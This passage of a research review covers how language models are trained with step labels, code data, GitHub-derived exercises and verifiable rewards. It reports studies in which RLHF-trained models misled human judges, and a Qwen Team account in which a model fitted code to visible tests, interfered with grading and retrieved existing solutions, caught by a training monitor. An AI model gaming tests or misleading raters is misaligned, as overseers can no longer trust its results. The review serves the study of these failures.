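OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. It collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Labellers knew the correct final answer and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. They mostly saw solutions with wrong final answers that the current reward model had rated highly, because these exposed the model's errors.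 In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on solutions chosen without this selection.

The finished reward model estimated the chance that each step was right and multiplied these together to score the whole solution. For every test problem, a separate language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked one. Its pick was correct on 78.2% of 500 problems. The researchers also tried 234 questions from science and mathematics exams published after the pretraining data was collected, with 100 solutions to each:

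| How the final answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on step labels | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 61.3% |

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the type of feedback. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a matched comparison on smaller models, using the large reward model in place of human labellers, and step labels still gave better results. They attribute the difference from DeepMind's result to scale, since in their data, too, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of final-answer labels.

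Only the reward model was trained on the 800,000 labels. The language model had learned to lay out its solutions in steps, but it had no RLHF. Some of the correct solutions that the reward model found appeared in only a few percent of the language model's attempts. This is a very pure form of elicitation, and the method can't solve a problem that the language model gets wrong every time.

Researchers soon published attempts to do without the labellers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) notes that getting a label for every step is hard. The usual substitute is to stop a solution after each step, let a model finish it many times from there, and count how often it reaches the known answer. A sharp drop in that count after a step suggests that the step contains a mistake. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*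 (2024) lists four methods that build their training data from such estimates.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also cites findings that step-level reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the two standard datasets, and that language models prompted to criticise each step do better. It is hard to tell from outside how many human step labels the large laboratories still buy. OpenAI, for example, declined in 2023 to describe GPT-4's training data or methods. The published work suggests that human step labels have become a supplement to automatic signals, at least in mathematics, where a known answer is usually available.

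### A disputed experiment on misleading raters

Lightman's labellers could see the correct answer and, for most of the project, only had to find one mistake. Raters usually have less information. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on fallible judgments makes a model better at its task or only better at persuading the raters.

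The first task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Then 35 recruits, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task was competition-style programming. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program, and could write their own tests and run the code. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions without knowing which model had produced them, and earned more for correct verdicts.

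For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on the general preferences of users of a public chatbot comparison site and one trained on earlier human verdicts about the same kind of question. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The reward's correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between judges.

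RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but judges approved their work more often and became worse at spotting errors.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
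| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows the study's main results, a rise of 24.1 points on reading and 18.3 on programming. With the task-specific reward, judges ended up doing worse than chance.

Changes in the programs help explain this. After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on running tests. Some faulty programs passed every test a judge wrote for them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the judge's first test. Judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

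Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward, which for programs meant passing all the benchmark's tests. These models gave correct answers more often and misled judges far less. This suggests that the harm came from the weak reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The reading experiment has serious problems, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text still settled the question, it answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could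 not check it. A model trained this way can do little except guess and argue well. When they re-ran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, replaced the old language model with a newer one, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the passage again. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in the original. The missing passage therefore accounts for most of the failure to learn. The decline in accuracy depended on the older model or its prompts, but they didn't test which.

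Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges. Their corrected model was right far more often, but only human judges could show whether its remaining mistakes had become more convincing. They didn't re-run the programming task either. They found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

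In their reply, Wen and colleagues defended the flawed rewards as part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that popular training software commonly truncates text. They still call the behaviour unintended because they never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive anyone, but they accept that people may define "unintended" differently.

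The critics are more convincing about the reading task. Even a hurried judge can look something up in the passage, as the study's judges could, but the reward model had no access to it. The programming result is stronger, but it is mainly evidence about weak tests, because the reward used no human ratings. The shop's weak test would do the same kind of harm. Both sides accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead. The critics note that this has already happened in products that learn from users' reactions, a danger that became widely known when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

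Together, the original and corrected reading experiments suggest that preference training raises correctness only when the reward can depend on correctness. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, collecting more of their ratings won't teach the model the difference.

### What ratings add once tests exist

Tests are often better than people at determining whether a program works. In the programming study, students had ten minutes per program and could run the code, but they still misjudged 31% of the programs the model wrote before RLHF. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, aim to make human preferences on code more reliable by running the programs, so that people don't have to judge them by their text alone.

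Tests don't capture everything that people want from code. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 language models on whether their code worked and whether it followed instructions about matters other than function. The two measures together predicted human preference substantially better than either did alone. For example, the shop's maintainer might get two fixes that both round up correctly and pass the test, but one changes a single line while the other rewrites the whole search page. Most maintainers would want the first. *SWE-IF* chose instructions that a program can check, so some of this preference can also become an automatic signal once someone has written it down.

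*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) trained models on pairs of better and worse programs. Despite the title, its pairs for security and conciseness came from rules rather than human ratings. The rules ranked a version without a known vulnerability above one that had it, and the shortest solution to a problem above the longest. Data like this can teach a model to write shorter code, but nobody judged whether the shorter programs were easier to read.

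Subjective judgments are harder to automate. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 experts rate about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets that differed in complexity, commenting, modularity or readability. They also asked 13 language models to choose, first between descriptions of two solutions and then between the programs themselves. The models often preferred one solution when reading the descriptions and the other when reading the code. Even the five most consistent models gave more extreme ratings than the experts and differed notably from them. A developer who replaced human raters with a model would therefore get different preferences, at least on style.

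Human ratings are therefore most useful for judging whether code is readable, suits the project and does what the person meant, which tests don't measure. These qualities can matter a great deal to someone who has to maintain the code. Training on human ratings is unlikely to raise scores on benchmarks that only run tests, except where following instructions more closely also helps the code pass.

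Existing data can also record such judgments. *Themis* (2026) trained reward models on more than 350,000 code preferences covering five criteria and eight programming languages. Some came from programming contests, which supply measurements of correctness, speed and memory use, and some from comparisons of model outputs. Qualities other than correctness are rarely covered in ordinary training data, so for these *Themis* used commits, the saved changes in a project's history. Each commit records a programmer replacing one version of the code with another, and most of those programmers were only trying to improve their own project.

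## Experiments on code and pull requests from GitHub

AI developers use most GitHub data without a reward model. They train language models to predict GitHub code as text, which teaches the models to continue what programmers wrote. More recently, they have also turned project histories into exercises that a program can grade, in which the model writes its own fix and learns from whether it works. The evidence for both methods is much stronger for coding than for reasoning in general.

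### Code as text to predict

OpenAI's Codex is the standard early example of a model trained on GitHub code. In May 2020, Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public repositories, the folders in which projects keep their code and its history. They discarded files that looked machine-generated and kept 159 gigabytes. They tested Codex on 164 programming problems, which they wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none.

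GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, was trained on a text collection that was 8% GitHub code. It solved 6.4% of the problems with one attempt at each and 21.3% with a hundred. GPT models of similar size trained without code stayed near zero even with a hundred attempts. By this practical test, training on code gave models an ability they had lacked.

Training on ordinary text contributed surprisingly little to Codex's coding skill. Codex models that started from GPT-3 learned faster than models that started from scratch but ended up no better, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. The choice of code mattered more. Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 28.8% to 37.7%. The popular explanation that early coding skill came from programmers' public work is therefore right, though the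 models did not have this skill before they were trained on code.

### Whether code improves other reasoning

A bolder claim is that training on code makes models better at reasoning about other things. This is somewhat plausible, since a program sets out its steps explicitly and each step depends on earlier ones. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters each, one trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the other on a similar 100 gigabytes plus 50 gigabytes of Python. The model trained on code did better on legal questions (28.7% against 27.0%), analogies (36.1% against 32.2%) and logic (40.9% against 36.4%), and about the same on science.

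These gains are small. The logic scores of 36.4% and 40.9% are what eight and nine correct answers out of 22 would give, so the gain there may be a single question. The model with code was also trained on 50% more data, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of code from that of more data. When Ma and colleagues added code at the later fine-tuning stage instead, scores on science and analogies fell slightly.

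The best-known study in favour is *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025), by Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at the AI company Cohere. They reported that adding code to the training data raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, and performance on code twelvefold, compared with training on text alone. The 8.2% is relative, so it would lift a score of 50 to about 54. The best overall results came when about a quarter of the training data was code. The models were small, with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters according to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, but the team expected the findings to hold for larger ones.

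In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in 92 existing open models and estimated that the best share of code was 15% to 25%. That range is a compromise between coding and language tasks. For language tasks alone, the best share was about 8%, and models with more than 25% code tended to do worse on them. Comparisons of existing models can mislead, because developers who chose a lot of code may also have made other unusual choices. Liu and colleagues therefore trained some small models of their own, and the results largely matched those from the existing models.

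*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty et al., 2025) found that more code improved performance on mathematics and tasks with structured output, but could harm it on tasks about grammar and real-world knowledge. The most detailed recent experiment suggests the opposite for mathematics.

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and trained models from scratch on mixtures drawn from it. They sorted the corpus into seven categories. "Code" meant only programs that could run on their own, without comments or explanations. A separate category held material that mixed code and language, such as a finance problem worked through with snippets of code. They removed the pure code, kept the mixed material, and increased everything else in proportion to keep the total amount of training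 the same.

Code improved programming performance a great deal, as expected, but the main model's average score on mathematics was 14.38% lower with pure code than without it. The score fell by 22.64% on MATH's competition-style questions and by 47.16% on OlympiadBench, a harder set, but barely changed on grade-school problems. These are all relative changes. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models, with more modest results. In the table, the first score in each pair is with pure code and the second is without it.

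| Model | Mathematics overall | 500 questions from MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 expert modules | 36.2 / 38.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
| 16 expert modules | 31.6 / 32.9 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| 5 billion parameters | 45.1 / 46.6 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| 1 billion parameters | 20.1 / 25.1 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

The overall difference is between 1.3 and 5 points. Results on the MATH questions are consistent across all four models, but on OlympiadBench all four did better with code, the reverse of the main result. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that pure code generally helps reasoning, but the size of the harm is much less certain.

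Two choices explain most of the disagreement with earlier work, and one is the definition of code. According to Zhao and colleagues, Aryabumi's team counted web formats such as HTML and Markdown as code, and these files often contain ordinary explanations. A model that improves after being trained on them may have learned from the explanations rather than from code.

The other choice is the fixed budget. Suppose code makes up 20% of the training data and mathematics 10%. If researchers remove the code and scale up everything else to replace it, mathematics rises to 12.5%, so the model without code also gets a quarter more mathematics. If the model trained with code then scores lower on mathematics, part of the reason is that it saw less mathematics. Ma and colleagues instead added code on top of the text. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time faces the trade-off that Zhao and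 colleagues measured, while one who has run short of good text may be closer to Ma's situation.

Zhao and colleagues credit the earlier gains to the mixtures of code and explanation. This is plausible, but they kept the mixtures in every run, so they didn't measure the effect of removing them. In their closest test, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the layout of code, used it to select mathematics texts with visible structure such as subgoals and derivation steps, and replaced ordinary mathematics texts with these. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56%, although grade-school scores fell by 6.29%. The selected texts were also about five times as long as those in the MATH corpus, so structure may not fully explain the gain.

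Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the idea in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned models on damaged versions of the same programs. Damaging a program's structure, such as by deleting all the spaces and line breaks, generally hurt performance more than damaging its meaning. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, and even models trained on programs with nonsensical comments remained competitive. However, the experiments only fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, and effects in pretraining may differ.

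Other evidence still favours real code. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained small models, leaving out one dataset at a time. Leaving out StarCoder, a collection of GitHub code, made the models worse at predicting mathematical text as well as code. The team measured prediction error rather than the number of problems solved, and a model can get better at predicting mathematical text without solving more problems.

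The disputed effects of code on reasoning are mostly gains or losses of a few points, far smaller than its effect on programming. Adding more GitHub code to pretraining is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the steep rise in mathematics scores.

### Turning a pull request into an exercise

The second use of GitHub relies on its records of code changes. A merged fix often comes with a bug report, the old code and a test, as with the shop's page count, and together these make a coding exercise.

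*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team turns pull requests into exercises. The team began with about 33.3 million from 2021 to 2025. It dropped very large changes and any without tests, gave priority to those with a linked bug report, and was left with about a million. It also removed any that overlapped with known benchmarks.

A language model then separates each change into the fix and the tests. An AI agent takes the repository as it was before the fix, adds the tests and tries to get the project running in an isolated container. Getting it running is often the hardest step, because a project may depend on particular versions of dozens of other programs. The agent also writes a short script that runs the tests and reports only pass or fail. If the maintainer's tests are awkward to run on their own, the agent may write a new test instead.

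The agent can switch the repository between its broken and repaired states. Its script has to fail in the broken state and pass in the repaired one. If it doesn't, the agent gets the result back and revises its work. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

A script can pass even this check without running the program, because it can tell the two states apart by searching the files for the text of the fix. Such a script would reject a correct fix with different wording and accept a broken one that contained the right phrase. The team therefore added a detector, which uses the same language model as the building agent, to read each script and reject those that don't run the code. When the team gave 320 pull requests to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, its scripts passed the two-state check for 85.0% of them, but passed it and also ran the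 code for only 77.8%.

The pipeline produced 807,693 exercises from 52,960 repositories. During training, the model gets the bug report and the old code, works through the repository for up to 200 turns, and earns a reward if its final version passes the script. Any fix that passes earns the same reward, so the model doesn't have to copy the maintainer's fix, which is only a reference.

*SWE-Universe* used the exercises in two ways, and the source of the improvement differs between them. First, a model with 480 billion parameters attempted the exercises, and 500,000 successful attempts were kept to train a model with 80 billion parameters. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people had checked, rose from 50.3% to over 61%. On a version with several programming languages, its score rose from about 31% to over 46%. This is distillation, because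 the smaller model learned from a larger model's solutions, although the pull requests supplied the problems and the marking.

The second use was RLVR. A model with 30 billion parameters practised on the exercises, and its score on the multi-language test rose from about 32% to 42%. Before training, the team removed exercises that were too easy or too hard for the starting model, which saved computing time because a model learns little from them under GRPO. The model therefore practised mainly on problems it could already solve some of the time, so the ten-point gain could be mostly elicitation.

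### A reward for resembling the human fix

Running a project's tests thousands of times takes a lot of computing. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, avoided running them by rewarding the model for writing a fix that looked like the one the maintainer had merged. The team assembled 11 million pull requests from public GitHub records and selected bug fixes with a linked report. The model received the report and the full text of the relevant files. These included some files that needed no change, because in earlier trials the model had learned to edit every file it saw. An answer in the wrong format scored −1, and any other answer scored from 0 to 1 based on how similar its text was to the human fix.

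Similarity is a poor guide to correctness. Chen and colleagues had already found that wrong programs often resemble a reference solution more closely than right ones do. The shop bug can show how. Suppose the maintainer wrote:

`pages = (total + 9) // 10`

In Python, `//` divides and drops the remainder, so this line rounds up. Another correct fix is `pages = math.ceil(total / 10)`. The faulty fix, `pages = total // 10 + 1`, always adds a page. The comparison function that *SWE-RL* used gives the correct alternative a similarity of 0.70 and the faulty fix 0.79, so a model trained on this pair would learn to prefer the faulty fix.

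The reward still worked on average. *SWE-RL* trained its model for 1,600 rounds of 512 attempts each, or about 820,000 attempts. The finished model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a record for models of its size in early 2025, though current models score far higher. For that score, the scaffold generated 500 candidate fixes for each issue and chose one using tests the model had written. With 20 candidates, the score was 33.6%.

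When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact copies of the human fix, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because real fixes vary too much for the model to reproduce them character for character. Partial credit for similarity was essential because it let the model learn from attempts that were close. Christiano's contractors also gave partial credit when they rewarded any progress in a racing game.

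In a simpler test, Wei and colleagues gave the model the right files and allowed it one attempt. Before training, it wrote its edits in the required format only 12.2% of the time and fixed 5.4% of the issues. After reinforcement learning, it got the format right 95.6% of the time and fixed 34.8%. Much of this apparent sixfold improvement came from writing answers that the scaffold could read. Among correctly formatted edits, the success rate fell from about 44% to 36%, but the original model may have managed the format mainly on easier issues, so the drop doesn't show that training made it worse. A better comparison is with a version that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on worked examples, which got the format right 96.2% of the time and fixed 29.6% of the issues, about five points fewer than the model trained with reinforcement learning.

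The most striking claim in *SWE-RL* is that practice on bug fixes improved general reasoning. The researchers tested this on tasks that weren't part of the training:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on examples | After *SWE-RL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Completing code that uses libraries | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
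| Mathematics, required answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, a second format also accepted | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The mathematics score rose by 10.5 points under strict marking but only 2.8 when the markers also accepted another common way of writing the answer, so nearly three quarters of the gain came from following the format. The large improvement in predicting a program's output looks genuine, but fine-tuning on examples achieved almost as much, and the task is still about code. Wei and colleagues also printed passages in which the trained model questioned its first idea or broke a problem into parts, but we can't tell from a few passages how often the original model already did the same.

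The remaining gain is small in mathematics, and there is hardly any in general knowledge. This is still notable for a model trained only on bug fixes, because narrow training often makes a model worse at everything else, as happened on several tests with the fine-tuned version. The result is weak evidence that training on GitHub's history improves reasoning in general.

### Faulty exercises and shortcuts

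Rewards based on tests avoid the problem of similarity but have their own faults. *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's later account, describes how the team used exercises from this pipeline and handled those with unclear instructions or mismatched tests.

Such faults were especially common among exercises that the model never solved. Many of these were impossible as written, so a developer might mistake them for the limit of the model's ability. The team built an AI judge that explores each repository and decides whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Training on the exercises that the judge accepted improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The judge also makes mistakes. *SWE-Universe* reports that an earlier version agreed with human labels about 79% of the time.

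Shortcuts are harder to remove because they depend on what the model does. The Qwen Team first blocked the obvious ones by deleting later history from the repositories and cutting off internet access where an exercise didn't need it. It then reviewed the model's attempts and found that the model had fitted its code to the visible tests in 30% of them and interfered with the grading system in about 8%. Both groups passed less often than average. This doesn't prove that the shortcuts were useless, because attempts that were already going badly may be more likely to involve them. The clear exception was the roughly 4% of attempts that retrieved an existing solution, which passed unusually often.

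Even a rare behaviour becomes more common during training if it earns extra reward. The team therefore added a monitor that examined the whole record of each attempt, including the commands the model ran and the files it opened, and reduced the reward for suspicious successes. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. The table compares training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. A clean pass is one that didn't trigger the monitor.

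| Version of SWE-bench | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor | Clean passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

Counting passes alone would have ranked the models the wrong way round on all three tests. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the unmonitored model's passes involved a shortcut. During training without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate could stay high while the rate of clean passes fell sharply, so a developer watching only the ordinary pass rate would have had no warning.

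The rise of 20 points in clean passes probably overstates the gain in ability. An issue that the unmonitored model solved through a shortcut doesn't count as a clean pass, even if the model could have solved it without one. To find out whether it could, the team would have had to test that model with every shortcut closed. The monitored model may also have learned tricks that the monitor didn't recognise, since the same monitor was used in training and to identify clean passes. The regular reviews reduce that risk but can't eliminate it.

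### Who wrote the code

When OpenAI collected the data for Codex in 2020, people had written nearly all the code on GitHub, apart from files generated by ordinary software. Models now write a growing share of the code that programmers submit, but this share is hard to measure because programmers often submit the code under their own names.

The filters developers describe don't solve this problem. Wei and colleagues removed pull requests with labels such as "bot" or the names of well-known automatic updating tools, but this doesn't catch changes that an assistant wrote and a person submitted. Their records ended in August 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. The *SWE-Universe* data, however, runs through 2025, and *SWE-Universe* lists filters for size, tests and linked reports but none for authorship.

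Models now also do much of the work of making the exercises. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline that started from 6 million pull requests, in which separate AI agents build the environment, write tests and write the problem statement. The agents write tests because many of the original pull requests lacked suitable ones.

Machine-written code on GitHub can still be useful training data. Aryabumi's team got a significant boost from synthetic code, made up of formally verified Python solutions to a set of problems, and the programs in Waheed and colleagues' experiments came from an OpenAI model. But machine-written code makes it harder to assign credit for a new model's progress, because the model is partly learning from older models, in an unplanned form of distillation. Those models learned from human programmers, either directly or through earlier models.

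People still contribute, but more often as users and reviewers than as authors. If an agent wrote both the fix and the test for the shop's page count, the human contributions to the resulting exercise would be the customer's complaint and the maintainer's decision to accept the change. That decision is informative only if the maintainer checked the code.

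## Experiments on whether automatically checked training adds new abilities

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Yue and colleagues describe as the first open-weight model to match or surpass OpenAI's reasoning model o1. An experimental version called R1-Zero matters more for the dispute over human feedback, because this stage of its training used no human-written reasoning to imitate and no raters to compare its answers. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions.

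*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards from two automatic checks. One compared the final answer with the known one, and the other checked for the required layout. Neither graded the reasoning in between, but the model still learned to check its own work and reconsider earlier steps. This kind of training produced better results on complex reasoning than training on examples alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model developed these habits through practice, without anyone programming them in.

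This is strong evidence against the claim that models needed paid raters to learn to reason at length. People still supplied the pretraining text and the practice problems, but a person writes each answer only once, and the model can practise on it any number of times. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied misled raters) describe the ideal human role as preparing a broad set of questions and answers. In practice, R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek gave R1 some example solutions before its reinforcement learning.

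R1-Zero's self-checking may not have been new either. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found such behaviour in base models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, counted how often a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote "Wait" while solving competition problems. The base model did so about 0.3 times per answer, and its RLVR-trained version about 5.7 times. This increase doesn't show whether training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

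### Base models given many tries

To test this, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained directly from them using RLVR. They gave each model 128 or 1,024 tries per problem, depending on the benchmark, far more than a user would. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to AIME, an American competition exam. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

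The trained models clearly outscored their base models with one try. The base models' scores rose faster as the number of tries grew, and they overtook the trained models somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 tries. Two trained models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30% ahead on that exam, but their base models overtook them too. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

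Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code. They tested one model trained on 12,000 programming problems and a stronger one with 14 billion parameters. Lucky guesses can't explain these results, because a program has to pass every test. In one published block of problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest questions, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, gaining one and losing four. Neither starting model was a base model. One had been trained to follow instructions and the other on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the code results show what RLVR did to models that had already had other training.

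Even in Yue and colleagues' own data, base models don't always beat trained models when given enough tries. In a more controlled experiment, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with six algorithms on the same 2,000 problems. With 256 tries, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on 500 MATH questions, and three did so on 821 held-out problems from the same source as the training set. Most of these differences were within about a point, so they are closer to ties than to wins.

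The gap opened when training continued. The table follows the algorithm GRPO, with scores in percent.

| Stage of training | Practice problems, 1 try | Held-out problems, 1 try | Held-out problems, 256 tries | MATH, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

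After step 150, the model kept improving on its training problems but gained little on new ones. Each step used 128 problems from a set of only 2,000, so the model had trained on each one about 29 times by the end. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from this repetition, and a larger set of problems might have reduced it.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the loss occurs mainly on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training can commit the model to one approach to such a problem, and if that approach is wrong, the rare successes disappear. Problems that the base model never solves contribute little to the loss.

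Simple remedies did not restore the trained model's ability to solve the problems it had lost. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, but it still fell behind. Increasing the attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left accuracy on one try about the same but greatly lowered the score at 128 tries.

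### Whether the reasoning was right

A model given many attempts may also reach the right number by accident. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had correctly answered 25 such questions, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The trained model had also correctly answered 25, of which 23 had at least one valid solution.

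For AIME, the team first removed questions that the model sometimes got right without showing any work, which left 18 of 30. The base model solved seven of the hardest ones. The team set one aside as ambiguous and found valid reasoning for five of the other six. The trained model solved six, four of them with valid reasoning. This evidence suggests that the base model's successes were mostly real, although the AIME sample is tiny.

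Checking a solution's reasoning is harder than it looks. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One is sound, but the other reaches the right answer by luck. The problem gives the number of residents who own each of four items, along with how many own exactly two and exactly three, and asks how many own all four. A correct solution adds the four ownership counts to get 2,024, then subtracts 905 for residents counted more than once. The model wrote 1,924 and 805. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the model still gets the correct answer, 73.

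Wen, Liu and colleagues addressed this weakness in their reply by counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. Reading thousands of solutions by hand would have taken too long, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge and checked its reliability on a sample. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with its RLVR-trained version. The base model caught up under ordinary scoring, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter scoring at every number of tries up to 1,024.

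They also explain why rewarding only correct answers should improve the reasoning behind them. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half use flawed reasoning, which does so 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6. Sound attempts average 0.3 more than that and flawed ones 0.3 less, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. The same holds whenever sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. This explains how sound reasoning can spread once a model produces some, but not how a model starts producing it on a problem where it never has.

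The measurement is better evidence than the theorem that training widens the range of problems a model can solve. If the base model could reason correctly through a problem even once in a few hundred tries, it should have caught up with the trained model under the strict scoring too. The judge is the measurement's weak point. With 1,024 tries, a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly approves a single solution, which would inflate the score of whichever model makes more plausible mistakes. A judge trained on polished reasoning may also reject valid solutions in a base model's messier style.

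The strict scoring can't explain the code results, because guessing was never much of a problem there. But not all code results match Yue's. Wen, Liu and colleagues cite another team's work, in which a trained model kept its lead on a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

### The contrast with distillation

In one experiment, distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve, but RLVR did not. Yue and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with two models built from it, one trained with RLVR and the other trained to imitate long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every number of tries. They concluded that a stronger teacher can pass on new patterns of reasoning, while current RLVR remains limited by the base model.

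This seems right as practical advice for someone with a small model. It is weaker evidence that RLVR can't create new reasoning, because the teacher was also trained with RLVR. DeepSeek-R1's solutions may reflect what a far larger base model learned in pretraining, what RLVR added to it, or both. Distillation also supplies much more information, since it trains the model on a whole worked solution to each problem, whereas an RLVR reward indicates only whether an attempt passed.

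### Longer training, combined skills and harder problems

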